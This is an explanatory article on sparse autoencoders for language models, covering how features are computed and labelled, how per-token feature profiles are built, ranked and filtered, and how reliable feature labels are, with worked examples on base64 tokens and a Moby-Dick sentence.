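# Reading Tokens and Texts Through Many Sparse Autoencoder Features at Once

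## Tokens, activations and sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to make a language model's internal state readable. At each token in a text, the language model holds a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which mean little individually. The SAE rewrites that list as a sum of a few components, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features match something a person can name, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. Most researchers study what a single feature means across many texts. They have paid less attention to what a reader can learn about a single text from all of its active features at once, which depends on where the features and their descriptions come from.

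### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens. A token is usually a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, though a single Arabic or Tamil character often takes up two tokens. The model turns each token into a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at "bank" can reflect the word "river" earlier in the sentence. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its output to the existing vector, so the state at any layer is the starting vector plus everything added so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this running total, which is usually called the residual stream.

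From here on, an activation is the vector at one token and one layer, so a text of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 activations at each layer. The vector may come from the residual stream or from inside an MLP, and its length depends on the model. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public collection of SAEs for the open Qwen models, covers residual streams of 2,048 numbers in a small model and 4,096 in a larger one.

Each number in an MLP activation is the output of one neuron. A neuron often stands for more than one thing, contrary to what researchers once hoped, so activations are hard to read number by number. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model at the AI company Anthropic that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more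 concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations, meaning its own mixture of neurons. The directions cannot all be at right angles, but they interfere little as long as few of the concepts occur at once.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and a neuron can come to respond to several different inputs without it. Bricken and colleagues give a toy example with one neuron, either on or off, and four equally common inputs that never occur together and are each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on for the first input only, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it is on for the first two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two inputs even though nothing is in superposition, so single neurons are a poor unit for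 reading a model whether or not the hypothesis holds.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

If concepts lie along directions, one can try to find the directions and write each activation as a sum of them. The SAE of Bricken and colleagues does so in two steps. An encoder takes the activation x and computes a strength for every feature:

f(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

Each row of the matrix W_e works as a detector for one feature. It forms a weighted sum of the numbers in x (after subtracting a constant vector b_d), adds an offset from b_e, and the function ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the strengths:

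x ≈ x̂ = b_d + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, a vector of length 1, and f_i(x) is the feature's strength on this token. Some papers call the features latents. The dictionary is the full set of features, and it usually has many more of them than the activation has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features for an MLP of 512 neurons. In later work, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) learned 16 million features from OpenAI's GPT-4 (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*), and Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) learned up to 34 million from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet (*Scaling Monosemanticity*).

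Working out 131,072 strengths from 512 numbers would be hopeless in general, since endlessly many combinations give the same sum. It becomes feasible only on the assumption that nearly all the strengths are zero. Training builds that assumption in through a loss with two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of all strengths, weighted by the constant λ. Raising λ shortens the lists of features but makes the reconstructions worse. Bricken and colleagues minimised this loss over about 8 billion activations.

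Ideally the second term would be the number of active features, whose average over tokens is called L0. But that number does not change when a weight changes by a tiny amount, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. The sum of strengths does have a slope, but penalizing it pulls every strength down, including those of features that are plainly present. This penalty is also why the directions must have length 1. Otherwise the SAE could halve every strength and double every direction, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active features.

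*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) describes the aim of the method as finding directions that each correspond to a meaningful feature the model uses. The loss has no term for meaning or for what the model later does with the activation, so both properties need separate evidence.

A feature's detector and direction can also differ. Bricken and colleagues found three features for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. Their directions are close together, but their detectors point further apart, which helps the SAE distinguish neighbouring cases.

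SAEs differ mostly in the last step of the encoder, which determines which features are active on a token. Suppose five features have raw encoder outputs of 4.0, 1.5, 0.6, 0.2 and −1.0 on some token. ReLU keeps every positive value, so four features are active. JumpReLU keeps a value only if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature during training, so if every threshold is 0.5, three features are active. TopK keeps the k largest values, however small they are, so with k = 2, two features are active.

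*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains that plain ReLU lets through weak false entries because the raw output for an absent concept tends to be low but is not always negative. A lower offset would remove these entries, but it would also understate the strength of every true entry. JumpReLU avoids this trade-off by setting values below a threshold to zero and leaving those above it unchanged. Its training loss penalises the number of active features directly. This loss gives no useful gradient for adjusting the threshold, so training estimates one from outputs close to the threshold. TopK needs no penalty because k fixes the number of active features, and Gao and colleagues train on the reconstruction term alone.

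A TopK SAE with k = 100 lists 100 features on a comma and 100 on a rare surname, so the length of the list carries no information about the token. With JumpReLU, the number of features varies around a target, as *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) notes of its own SAE, which has a target of 50. A variant of TopK called BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch of tokens during training and applies one common threshold afterwards, so its lists also vary in length. Public collections use both main designs. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists TopK for Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope, and JumpReLU for Gemma Scope and its successor. Barez and colleagues put the usual k between 32 and 150. Some of the k features listed for a token are dense, meaning that they are active on a large share of all tokens.

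### How a feature gets its label

Training gives each feature an index number but no name. People called feature 3,450 in one of Anthropic's dictionaries "the Arabic script feature" only after looking at the texts on which it was active. With millions of features, a language model has to do this work, and the short description it writes is the feature's label.

Bricken and colleagues first ran a large body of text through the model and the SAE and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they gave the language model Claude 2 up to 49 snippets, with the feature's strength on each token rounded to a scale from 0 to 9. Ten snippets came from the top of the feature's range, 24 came from twelve lower bands, and five were random. The last ten showed the tokens that most activate the feature in other contexts, because a feature for "the" in writing about machine learning looks much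 like a general feature for "the" when judged only by its strongest examples. They also gave Claude the output tokens that the feature makes most and least likely. To score Claude's description of the feature, they gave only that description to a new session and had it predict the feature's strengths on 60 new snippets.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe a cheaper, open version of this procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They collected feature strengths over 10 million tokens and, for each feature, showed 40 snippets of 32 tokens to Llama 3.1 70B, an open model. This costs about $200 per million features. They score the labels by asking a second model simpler questions, such as whether a given snippet should activate the feature if the label is right.

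The label depends on which snippets are chosen. When Paulo and colleagues used only the strongest examples, the labels were specific but often too narrow to cover weaker activations. When they sampled evenly from all levels of strength, some labels were too broad to be informative. Windows of 32 tokens also suit features that depend on nearby words, and they expect their method to do badly on features that stay active over longer stretches. Other features can't easily be described by their input. One in Google's Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation, but the texts that activate it share no simple pattern.

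A wrong label can also score well. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scores well under an older method because it covers every case where the feature is active, and the method gives little weight to the many other uses of "stop" where the feature is inactive.

Even a good label is more reliable at some activation strengths than at others. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens of Anthropic's small model and 81 percent of the tokens on which feature 3,450 is active. That share rises from 25 percent where the feature is barely active to 98 percent where its strength is above 5. Templeton and colleagues saw the same pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, where the Golden Gate Bridge feature responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. A reader who sees "Arabic script" in the list for a token should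 therefore check the feature's strength before relying on the label.

### Feature first and data first

Labelling starts with a single feature. Researchers gather the texts on which it is active and look for what those texts share. Templeton and colleagues introduce the Golden Gate Bridge feature with passages from the 20 texts that activate it most. Bricken and colleagues had built a public browser for this purpose in 2023. It shows example texts for every feature in 90 dictionaries, along with each feature's effects on the model's output.

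Alongside it they published a second view, which instead starts from a text and shows every feature active on each token, for 25 texts. The practice of reading a text through all of its active features began with this data-first view.

The study of Arabic script by Bricken and colleagues shows why one might want to see all the active features together. In a random sample of texts, feature 3,450, which responds to Arabic script, misses five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic counterpart of "the". It also tends to miss the first token of any character that takes up two tokens. When Bricken and colleagues laid out all the features active on a snippet of Arabic, they found that other Arabic features cover these gaps. Feature 3,134 is active on exactly those prefixes, and feature 3,399 is active on the first tokens of the divided characters. The dictionary represents Arabic script through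 several features that are active on different tokens, so a reader who follows only one of them will underestimate how well the SAE tracks the script.

The base64 features divide up base64 strings in a similar way. A dictionary of 512 features has one feature for all such strings. A dictionary of 4,096 has three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for strings that decode into ordinary text. This is an example of the feature splitting that occurs in larger dictionaries. From which of the three is active on a token, a reader can learn more than that the token is base64. DNA sequences, by contrast, have a single feature in the larger dictionary, and towards the end of a long sequence it is the only feature active. The amount a reader can learn from the active features therefore depends on the text as well as on the SAE.

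Most SAEs produce a great deal to read. Feature-first work grows with the size of the dictionary but only has to be done once. At the price Paulo and colleagues give, labels for a dictionary of 64,000 features cost about $13. Data-first reading starts afresh with every text, and the number of entries is the number of tokens times L0. Most SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* have an L0 of 50 or 100. At an L0 of 100, a text of 1,000 tokens, roughly two pages, yields 100,000 entries at a single layer, each with a label and a strength. A person reading one entry per second would need almost 28 hours to read them all, though many repeat, since a feature for the topic of a passage may be active on hundreds of its tokens. The collection has an SAE for each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, which brings the total for the same text to 3.6 million entries.

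## What a feature profile is and how one is built

Nobody can read 100,000 entries, so a reader who wants to use all the features active on a text has to shorten the list. Readers usually take one token or passage at a time, sort its features by some measure of importance, drop most of them and read the labels of the rest. Each step loses information, and different choices can produce quite different lists for the same token.

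### The active set, the profile and the labelled profile

The active set of a token contains every feature with a strength above zero:

A(x) = {i : f_i(x) > 0}

A feature profile also records the strengths:

P(x) = {(i, f_i(x)) : i in A(x)}

People usually read a labelled profile, in which each feature's label replaces its index number. Pooling combines the profiles of a passage's tokens into one profile for the whole passage.

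The profile with strengths keeps the most information. Anyone with the dictionary can compute the reconstruction x̂ from this profile, so it loses only the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the active features do not reproduce.

The active set also loses the strengths, so a feature that is barely active counts as much as one near its maximum, even though labels are least reliable at low strengths. For some purposes this doesn't matter much. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) keep the strengths when searching a collection for texts with some property, but reduce them to on or off when counting how many texts contain a concept.

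A labelled profile leaves out the features' directions. Readers therefore cannot use the labels alone to reconstruct an activation or to tell that two features point in almost the same direction, as the base64 features do.

### Choosing a layer and an SAE

A profile describes a single layer. Gao and colleagues trained their SAEs on a layer about five sixths of the way through GPT-4, because they expected that layer to contain many features without being specialised for predicting the next token. Jiang and colleagues use layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. They call Llama a "reader model" because the texts it processes can come from any source, including other language models.

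The SAE's L0 determines how long the profile is. A longer profile can capture more of the original vector, but its features can be harder to recognise. Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, measured this trade-off with SAEs trained on the output of SimLM, a search model that turns each passage into a single vector. They showed a language model nine passages that strongly activate a feature and one that does not, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded 86 percent of the time when the SAE had 32 active features per passage, and 76 percent of the time when it had 128. The same increase in active features reduced the reconstruction error from 19 to 11 percent of the error from always predicting the average vector.

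*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that L0 is not a neutral setting, because an SAE whose L0 is too low mixes concepts that tend to occur together. Choosing the lowest L0 that gives a tolerable reconstruction can therefore produce a short profile that looks tidy but contains impure features.

### Encoding and ranking

With the layer and SAE fixed, the reader runs the text through the model, takes the activation at the chosen token and applies the encoder. In a typical language model, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so its activation doesn't reflect any later text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) therefore put the context first and the item of interest last, and read only the item's tokens.

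As an invented example, take the token "Java" in the sentence "She moved to Java in 1998". The activation can reflect "She moved to" but not the date. Suppose that five features are active, far fewer than in most real profiles:

| Feature | Strength | Maximum strength | Share of tokens on which it is active | Strength as share of maximum | Strength × −ln(share of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
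| Position in the text | 12 | 15 | 60% | 80% | 6.1 |
| Proper noun | 8 | 10 | 20% | 80% | 12.9 |
| Indonesian places | 3 | 6 | 0.01% | 50% | 27.6 |
| Relocation | 2 | 4 | 0.3% | 50% | 11.6 |
| Programming languages | 1 | 12 | 0.1% | 8% | 6.9 |

Ranking by raw strength puts position first and proper noun second. Both are correct, but they would also rank near the top for many other tokens. Yang and colleagues ran into this problem with real profiles when matching items that mean the same thing in different formal systems, such as one theorem written for two proof checkers. One of their features, labelled "mathematical or programming notation", is active on 99 percent of tokens in a large mixed collection of text. When they compared 2,315 correctly matched pairs by raw strength, this feature was among the five largest contributors to the similarity in 99 percent of the pairs. It even supplied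 53 percent of the similarity between the Chinese word for "fee" and the English "fee for conference".

Dividing each strength by the feature's maximum corrects for differences in scale. A strength of 1 is high for a feature that never exceeds 1.2, but low for the programming feature, which can reach 12. In the example, this ranking shows how weak the programming feature is, but position and proper noun still tie for first. The maximum also depends on which texts someone has searched. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chen and Lindsey describe a bomb-related feature whose strength on the text "@Ovo bombayrocks" was 115 percent of the highest value among its published examples.

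The last column multiplies strength by rarity, measured as −ln(p), where p is the share of tokens on which a feature is active. Rarity is zero for a feature that is always active and rises by 2.3 with every tenfold drop in p. The product is highest for Indonesian places, at 27.6, and lowest for position, at 6.1. The idea comes from text search, where inverse document frequency (IDF) keeps words like "the" from dominating the results. Yang et al. and Park et al. both use the standard version, log(N/(1 + n)), where N is the number of items in a collection and n is the number on which the feature is active.

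Park and colleagues show the effect on a passage about prices and incomes in the 1960s. Common and abstract features, such as "Definitions and concept distinctions in text", dominate the ranking before the weighting is applied. A feature for historical financial and social benchmarks around 1960 then ranks first with a score of 5.8, compared with 1.6 for a feature for income.

The weighting makes lists easier to read, and results from Yang and colleagues suggest that it also makes profiles better at matching items. Using Gemma 2 9B, they found that unweighted profiles matched items less well than the original activations in 15 of 18 comparisons, while weighted profiles did better in all 18. Rarity alone does not explain the gain, since a dictionary of random directions with the same weighting did worse than the activations on every task. On one task, weighted profiles improved steadily as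 the dictionary grew from 16,000 to a million features, while unweighted ones got slightly worse.

Rarity depends on the reference collection, however. If the texts were all travel guides to Indonesia and the Indonesian feature were active on 5 percent of tokens, its score would drop from 27.6 to 9.0, behind the proper noun and relocation features. The weighting can also move weak, doubtful entries up the ranking. In the table, the programming languages feature moves above the position feature even though it is at only 8 percent of its maximum. None of the three rankings measures a feature's effect on the model's output, which requires a separate calculation.

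### Filtering and attaching labels

The reader then decides which features to drop. Common filters keep the top few features, require a minimum strength, or exclude features that are active on too many tokens. Excluding features active on more than 10 percent of tokens would leave Indonesian places, relocation and programming languages in the "Java" profile.

Another kind of filter selects features by their labels. Jiang and colleagues wanted to group 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems by how they were written, so they kept only the 500 features with labels most similar to "step by step reasoning". One of the resulting groups used words like "First" and "Then", and another used connectives like "so" and "since". Methods based on ordinary text embeddings instead grouped the solutions by subject, such as money or time. A filter like this makes the profile more useful for one question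 by removing most of the features relevant to others.

Labels usually come from an existing list, which may have gaps. Jiang and colleagues found labels for 61,521 of the 65,536 features in their dictionary. They suggest the others may be missing because Goodfire, which trained the SAE, had removed many features related to harmful content. If so, someone screening texts for such content would lack some of the most relevant labels. Existing labels can also fit poorly, so Jiang and colleagues rewrote some. Relabelling the whole dictionary using chat conversations and a mixed collection of text improved searches of texts similar to those sources.

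People can learn a good deal about a passage from the finished list. Park and colleagues gave six graduate students the labels and rarity-weighted strengths for a passage and asked them to pick the matching passage from ten. The students were right in 94 percent of 600 trials, while guessing would have been right 10 percent of the time. But the nine wrong passages were random, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough. The test therefore shows that profiles convey the gist of a passage, but it is much weaker evidence that they capture its details.

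### Dense features

A filter on how often features are active mainly removes dense features, which most researchers define as those active on more than 10 percent of tokens. A dictionary contains few dense features, but they make up a sizable part of each profile. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied SAEs with about 16,000 features for the small model Gemma 2 2B. Its counts imply roughly 105 dense features at layer 25. L0 is the sum of all the features' activation rates, so these 105 add more than ten entries to the average token's profile.

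Researchers often treated dense features as noise. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained why training allows them. A penalty on L0 depends only on the average activation rate across the dictionary, so one feature active on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as 500 features each active on 0.1 percent. Adding a penalty on the squared rates largely eliminated dense features but made reconstructions slightly worse. Smith and colleagues were unsure whether this was an improvement, because the dense features might have been meaningful, or the new penalty might have split each of them into several rarer features that were just as hard to interpret.

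Sun and colleagues tested whether dense features come from the training method or from the language model. They took the activations at layer 25, removed the directions that the dense features span, and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of other features, the new SAE still learned dense ones. This is good evidence that dense features reflect something in the model's activations.

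Many dense features come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A feature's strength cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two features to cover both directions along a line. According to *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper, the members of a pair are never active together. SAEs trained from different random starting points find the same overall space of dense directions but divide it into different features. A label for one dense feature may therefore apply only to one SAE, even if the others capture the same information.

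Sun and colleagues sorted the dense features into six kinds, with a test for each:

| Kind | What the features track | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with the distance above 0.4, in either direction |
| Context-binding | The topic at this point, which differs from text to text | When adding the feature's direction changes the topic of the model's continuation, the change is the expected one more than 75% of the time |
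| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on which token comes next; some affect how uncertain the prediction is | More than 0.2 of the detector lies in the ten directions that matter least to the output |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens that the feature most promotes, or most suppresses, start with the same letter |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" | Word class predicts whether the feature is active with a score above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance |
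| Principal component | The direction along which activations vary most | Cosine similarity with that direction above 0.75 |

Different kinds of dense features appear at different depths. Features for sentence and paragraph position are prominent before layer 10, context-binding features occur mostly in the middle layers, and alphabet features become dense only at the end. The choice of layer therefore affects what a filter removes. At layer 25, nullspace features make up 40 percent of the dense features and alphabet features another 20 percent.

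Context-binding features pose the biggest problem for anyone relying on labels. At layer 12, one opposite pair seems to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model by adding the direction of one feature in such a pair to the activation while the model wrote a continuation. A second language model then judged which feature's example passages the continuation resembled. For the eleven most successful pairs, the judge was undecided in 2 to 5 percent of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53 to 80 percent when they came from other texts. If these features take on a different meaning in each text, no fixed label can be right, but Sun and colleagues could not rule out that each has a single meaning too abstract to describe.

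Filtering out dense features can thus remove information about grammar, position, the current topic and the model's uncertainty. A reader who only wants to know which "Java" the sentence means may not need most of this, but someone studying the model's confidence would lose relevant evidence. The filter also removes much of the activation. If the five directions in the "Java" example were at right angles, the position and proper noun directions would account for 94 percent of the squared length of their sum.

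The value of the unexplained dense features is harder to judge. Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense features they found and suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of rarer features. Chen and Batson at Anthropic had plausible interpretations for six of the ten densest features in a dictionary of 30 million, including features for commas, newlines and possible ends of sentences. That dictionary came from a transcoder, a related tool that predicts the output of MLPs instead of reconstructing an activation.

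Dense features can also make average label scores misleading. Smith and colleagues imagine a dictionary in which almost every feature detects one particular pair of words, while a small number of unreadable features do the rest of the reconstruction. The average label score would be very high, but nearly every profile would consist mostly of unreadable entries. They recommend weighting each label's score by how often its feature is active. In their own SAEs, more frequently active features tended to have worse label scores.

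### From a profile to a claim

Suppose a reader sees "proper noun", "Indonesian places" and "relocation" on the token "Java". The reader concludes that the model has understood the sentence as describing a move to the Indonesian island, and that this will influence what it writes next. That inference rests on four premises:

1. The labels hold on this input.
2. The features' meanings add up to the meaning that the reader gives the whole list.
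3. The dictionary has not hidden the concept or divided it among several features.
4. The model uses the features that are active.

A good score is only partial evidence that a label is reliable for the text being read. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) scores a label by the share of correct predictions on new texts, so a label can score 90 percent and still fail on that kind of text. For example, Anthropic's bomb feature looked specific to making bombs because its published example texts came from a narrow dataset, but Chen and Lindsey found that it also responds to usernames, names in computer code and a bomb emoji.

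Even with correct labels, a list of features doesn't show how they relate to each other. "Relocation" and "Indonesian places" would fit someone leaving Java as well as someone arriving, so the reader has to supply the relation. In this case the reader can get it from the sentence itself, but then the conclusion doesn't come from the profile alone.

Hidden and divided concepts matter most when a reader draws conclusions from a feature's absence. The "Java" profile has no entry for islands, but the model may still represent Java as an island. The feature for Indonesian places might be active in place of an island feature (feature absorption), or the information might be in the reconstruction error. A concept can also look weak because several features share it, as when Arabic script is split among features that cover different tokens.

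The encoder only detects a pattern in the activation, so a feature can be active without the model using it. Later layers might ignore the weak programming feature on "Java" entirely. Jiang and colleagues don't need to assume that the model uses the features, because they use profiles to learn about texts and can check the results against the texts themselves. Their profiles suggested that the model Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions unusually often, and a language model that read the responses found this behaviour 20 percentage points more often in Grok-4's responses than in those of other leading models. A claim about how the reader model processes a sentence needs a different check, such as changing the activation and observing what the model does, as Sun and colleagues did with the context-binding features.

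## Reading the profile of a single token

In a small model, the profile of one token can be short enough for a reader to check every entry against the sentence. Two published examples show how much a reader can learn this way. Both use the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues and its dictionary of 4,096 features.

### Three features for base64

The three base64 features in this dictionary looked like a fault at first, because a single feature covered the same tokens in the smaller dictionary. All three make similar next tokens more likely, such as "zf", "mF" and "Gp". One is active mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. Bricken and colleagues found one large difference between these two features' effects on the output, which is that the digit feature supports digits as next tokens much less than the letter feature does.

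They think the cause is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. It joins neighbouring digits, so "Bq89mp" becomes "Bq", "89" and "mp". A single-digit token is therefore never followed by another digit. This holds even in a random string, so the model can predict base64 slightly better by treating digits and letters differently.

The remaining feature at first seemed to follow no rule, but it responds strongly to the token "ICAgICAg". Base64 writes every three bytes as four characters, and "ICAg" stands for three spaces, so this token stands for six. Decoding the strings in each feature's strongest examples showed that this feature's strings contained stretches of ASCII text, the standard code for English letters and punctuation, while those for the letter and digit features contained none.

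Suppose the token is "8" and both the digit feature and the ASCII feature are active. The digit feature indicates that this "8" belongs to a base64 string rather than a price or a date, and that something other than a digit comes next, but the string could still encode an image. The ASCII feature indicates that the string encodes text, though it could also be active on a letter. A reader needs both features to identify the token as a digit inside encoded text. If the ASCII feature were inactive, that would be weak evidence that the string encodes something else.

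This interpretation is unusually secure because a reader can confirm it without the profile, by decoding the string and looking up how the tokenizer handles digits. Few profiles concern anything so well defined, and Bricken and colleagues say they picked base64 partly for that reason. Even here, the outside check needs care. Their simple statistical test for base64 had a correlation of only 0.38 with the letter feature. They attribute the low correlation mostly to the test, which also accepted hexadecimal strings, although those have a separate feature.

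### Four features on "growing"

The profile of a token in ordinary prose is harder to read. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) used the public data-first view of the same dictionary to examine a sentence near the start of *Moby-Dick*: "Whenever I find myself growing grim about the mouth". On the token "growing", only four features have strengths that don't round to zero at two decimal places. The table gives each feature's human-written label, its shortened automatic label, and what it adds in Grindrod's reading.

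| Feature | Strength as share of maximum | Human label | Automatic label | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 347 | 45% | "grow"/"grown" | Forms of "grow", especially for literal increases in size or quantity | Which verb it is |
| 3962 | 15% | Words predicting me/myself/I ? | First-person pronouns, actions, and adverbs about the passage of time | The speaker is describing a change in himself over time |
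| 3139 | 12% | Word endings with "-ing" | Verbs ending in "-ing" | The form of the verb |
| 3663 | 8% | Physical/human-body-related verbs | Physical actions and states involving force or effort | The verb is about a part of the body |

The automatic label for feature 3663 doesn't fit, since growing grim takes no physical effort. Grindrod therefore read the feature's strongest examples, which included "his knees flexed" and "her nostrils flared", and concluded that it responds to verbs that go with body parts. With that correction, all four features seem to describe how the sentence uses "growing".

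The corrected label also has a problem. The activation at "growing" can't reflect the word "mouth", because the model has processed only "Whenever I find myself growing" at that point. The feature might reflect "myself", a weak prediction that a body part will follow, or nothing in particular. The label seems to fit so well because the reader knows how the sentence ends.

The other three entries are safer, although entry 3962 also needed some interpretation. Its automatic label lists pronouns, actions and adverbs as alternatives, but Grindrod treats them as conditions that "growing" meets all at once.

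Grindrod asks whether a word's meaning in a language model is made up of features, as the meaning of "king" might be made up of masculine, royal, leader and head of a family. He concludes that this view is not plausible at present. For "growing", the feature for forms of "grow" supplies nearly all of the core meaning, so the others add little. He connects this to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's objection to definitions. If "red" means "coloured" plus something else, the something else is already enough to pick out red, and "coloured" adds nothing. Features also vary in strength, and it is unclear what "king" would mean with half as much "royal".

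Features also look too specialised to be the basic parts of meaning. Grindrod drew 25 at random from SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, and they included one for air conditioning systems and one for the "namespace" keyword in code. He also looked at an SAE trained to make some of its features more general, but one feature in its most general group was still about error handling in a particular kind of code compilation.

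Grindrod prefers to treat features as units on a par with words, which have their meaning through their similarity to other words and features. One could object that features must be parts of an activation, because the SAE rebuilds each activation by adding features together. In reply, he compares this to printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten strips. Many strips would be identical, and they could be combined to make different words, but no strip would mean anything.

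His evidence is one token, chosen because it was clean, and some lists of labels. That is enough reason not to assume the view is true, but hardly enough to refute it. Someone reading a profile doesn't need the view anyway, because a feature for "-ing" endings helps describe how a sentence uses "growing" whether or not the feature is part of what the word means.

### What role each feature plays

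Both examples mix different kinds of features, and sorting them makes a profile easier to read. Some features describe the current token, like those for forms of "grow" and for "-ing". Context features describe the kind of text around the token, such as a DNA sequence or a base64 string. Topic features describe the subject matter, like one reported by Paulo and colleagues that is active in passages about food, especially leftovers. Other features are best understood by the token they predict next, like one in a dictionary of Bricken and colleagues that predicts the "19" in "COVID-19".

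Many features combine two of these roles by responding to one token in one kind of context. In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred features that mainly respond to "the", each in different surroundings. They think such features let the model predict the next word more precisely. With separate features for "the" and for physics, it could only raise the probability of words that tend to follow "the" and of words that tend to occur in physics. A feature for "the" in physics can favor the words that tend to follow "the" in physics texts.

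Sorting by role can also explain entries that look like mistakes. One feature is strongest on "the" in mathematical writing, but it is also active on "special" and "this". All three words come before a noun phrase, and in the output the feature raises the probability of words such as "denominator". The activations on "special" and "this" would look like errors only if the feature were labeled "the, in mathematics".

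In a one-layer model, every feature has a fairly direct effect on the next token, so a reader can always examine both the inputs that activate a feature and its effect on the output. This is harder in larger models. Still, Paulo and colleagues found that features in Gemma 2 9B whose inputs were hard to describe tended to have effects that were slightly easier to describe. An entry that seems unrelated to the current token may therefore relate to the text that follows.

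Of the four features on "growing", two describe the token, one describes the speaker or the words likely to follow, and the fourth, the body feature, is doubtful. None of them is about the topic.

### Whether the labels hold on this input

All of this depends on the first premise, that each label is true of the token. Three of the four features on "growing" are active at 15 percent of their maximum or less, the range where labels are least reliable.

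The best-known evidence comes from a blind test by Bricken and colleagues. They divided the range of each feature or neuron, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from each. One of them then formed an interpretation of the whole feature or neuron and scored how well the examples from each interval fitted it. The score, out of 14, also covered his confidence, how specific the interpretation was, and whether it matched the effects on the output. He scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and examples from higher intervals fitted the interpretation better than those from lower ones.

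This test was small, and its only rater was also an author, but a larger, automated test supports the same conclusion. Paulo and colleagues labelled more than 500 features and tested each label on examples from each tenth of the feature's range. All labels were less accurate on weaker examples, and those written from only the strongest examples lost accuracy fastest.

In one case they describe, a feature was labeled from its strongest examples as being about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, but it also activates on "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. A reader who finds this feature weakly active on "Buffy" and trusts the label will conclude that the model is representing a protective barrier. A label written from the feature's whole range of activations covered these uses and raised accuracy from 74 to 93 percent on one test. But sampling the whole range made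 the food feature's label much worse. It became a vague statement about prepositions and articles and did barely better than chance.

It is not settled why features behave differently at low strengths. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a feature's direction may differ slightly from the one the model uses, so the feature also responds weakly to something else. If so, some weak entries have no correct label.

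*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested labels from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, by having a language model write sentences to match them. A sentence counted as a success if it activated the feature at least half as strongly as the strongest of ten top examples. The success rate ranged from 9 to 75 percent, depending on the model and layer, with only ten features tested per layer. One label described contractions with "n't", but the feature responded only to "can't" and not to "won't" or "don't".

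What these low success rates mean for a profile depends on how a label is wrong. A label that is too broad is still true whenever its feature is active, but it tells the reader less than it could, as "contractions with n't" does on "can't". A label that is too narrow can be false, as the buffer label is on "Buffy". Writing text from labels mostly exposes the broad ones, because it tests whether a feature is active where its label applies. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) studies this property, called sensitivity. The buffer label could easily pass a sensitivity test, since text about buffers does activate the feature. The low success rates are therefore more reason for caution when drawing conclusions from a missing feature than when reading the active ones.

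An example from Paulo and colleagues is more relevant to reading a profile. They took a random passage in which a man describes a woman's "awesome opportunity", and printed labels for eight strongly active features from several layers, without selecting the features by label or score. A label for female pronouns and nouns fits well, since the passage contains "her" and "she". Another label is for adjectives about expertise, such as "skilled" and "qualified", but the passage contains none. That label scores 88 and 83 percent on their two main tests, where randomly assigned labels score about 51. A third is for online accounts and transactions, which the passage doesn't mention. Eight labels are too few to estimate an error rate, but these two didn't fit the passage even though their features were strongly active.

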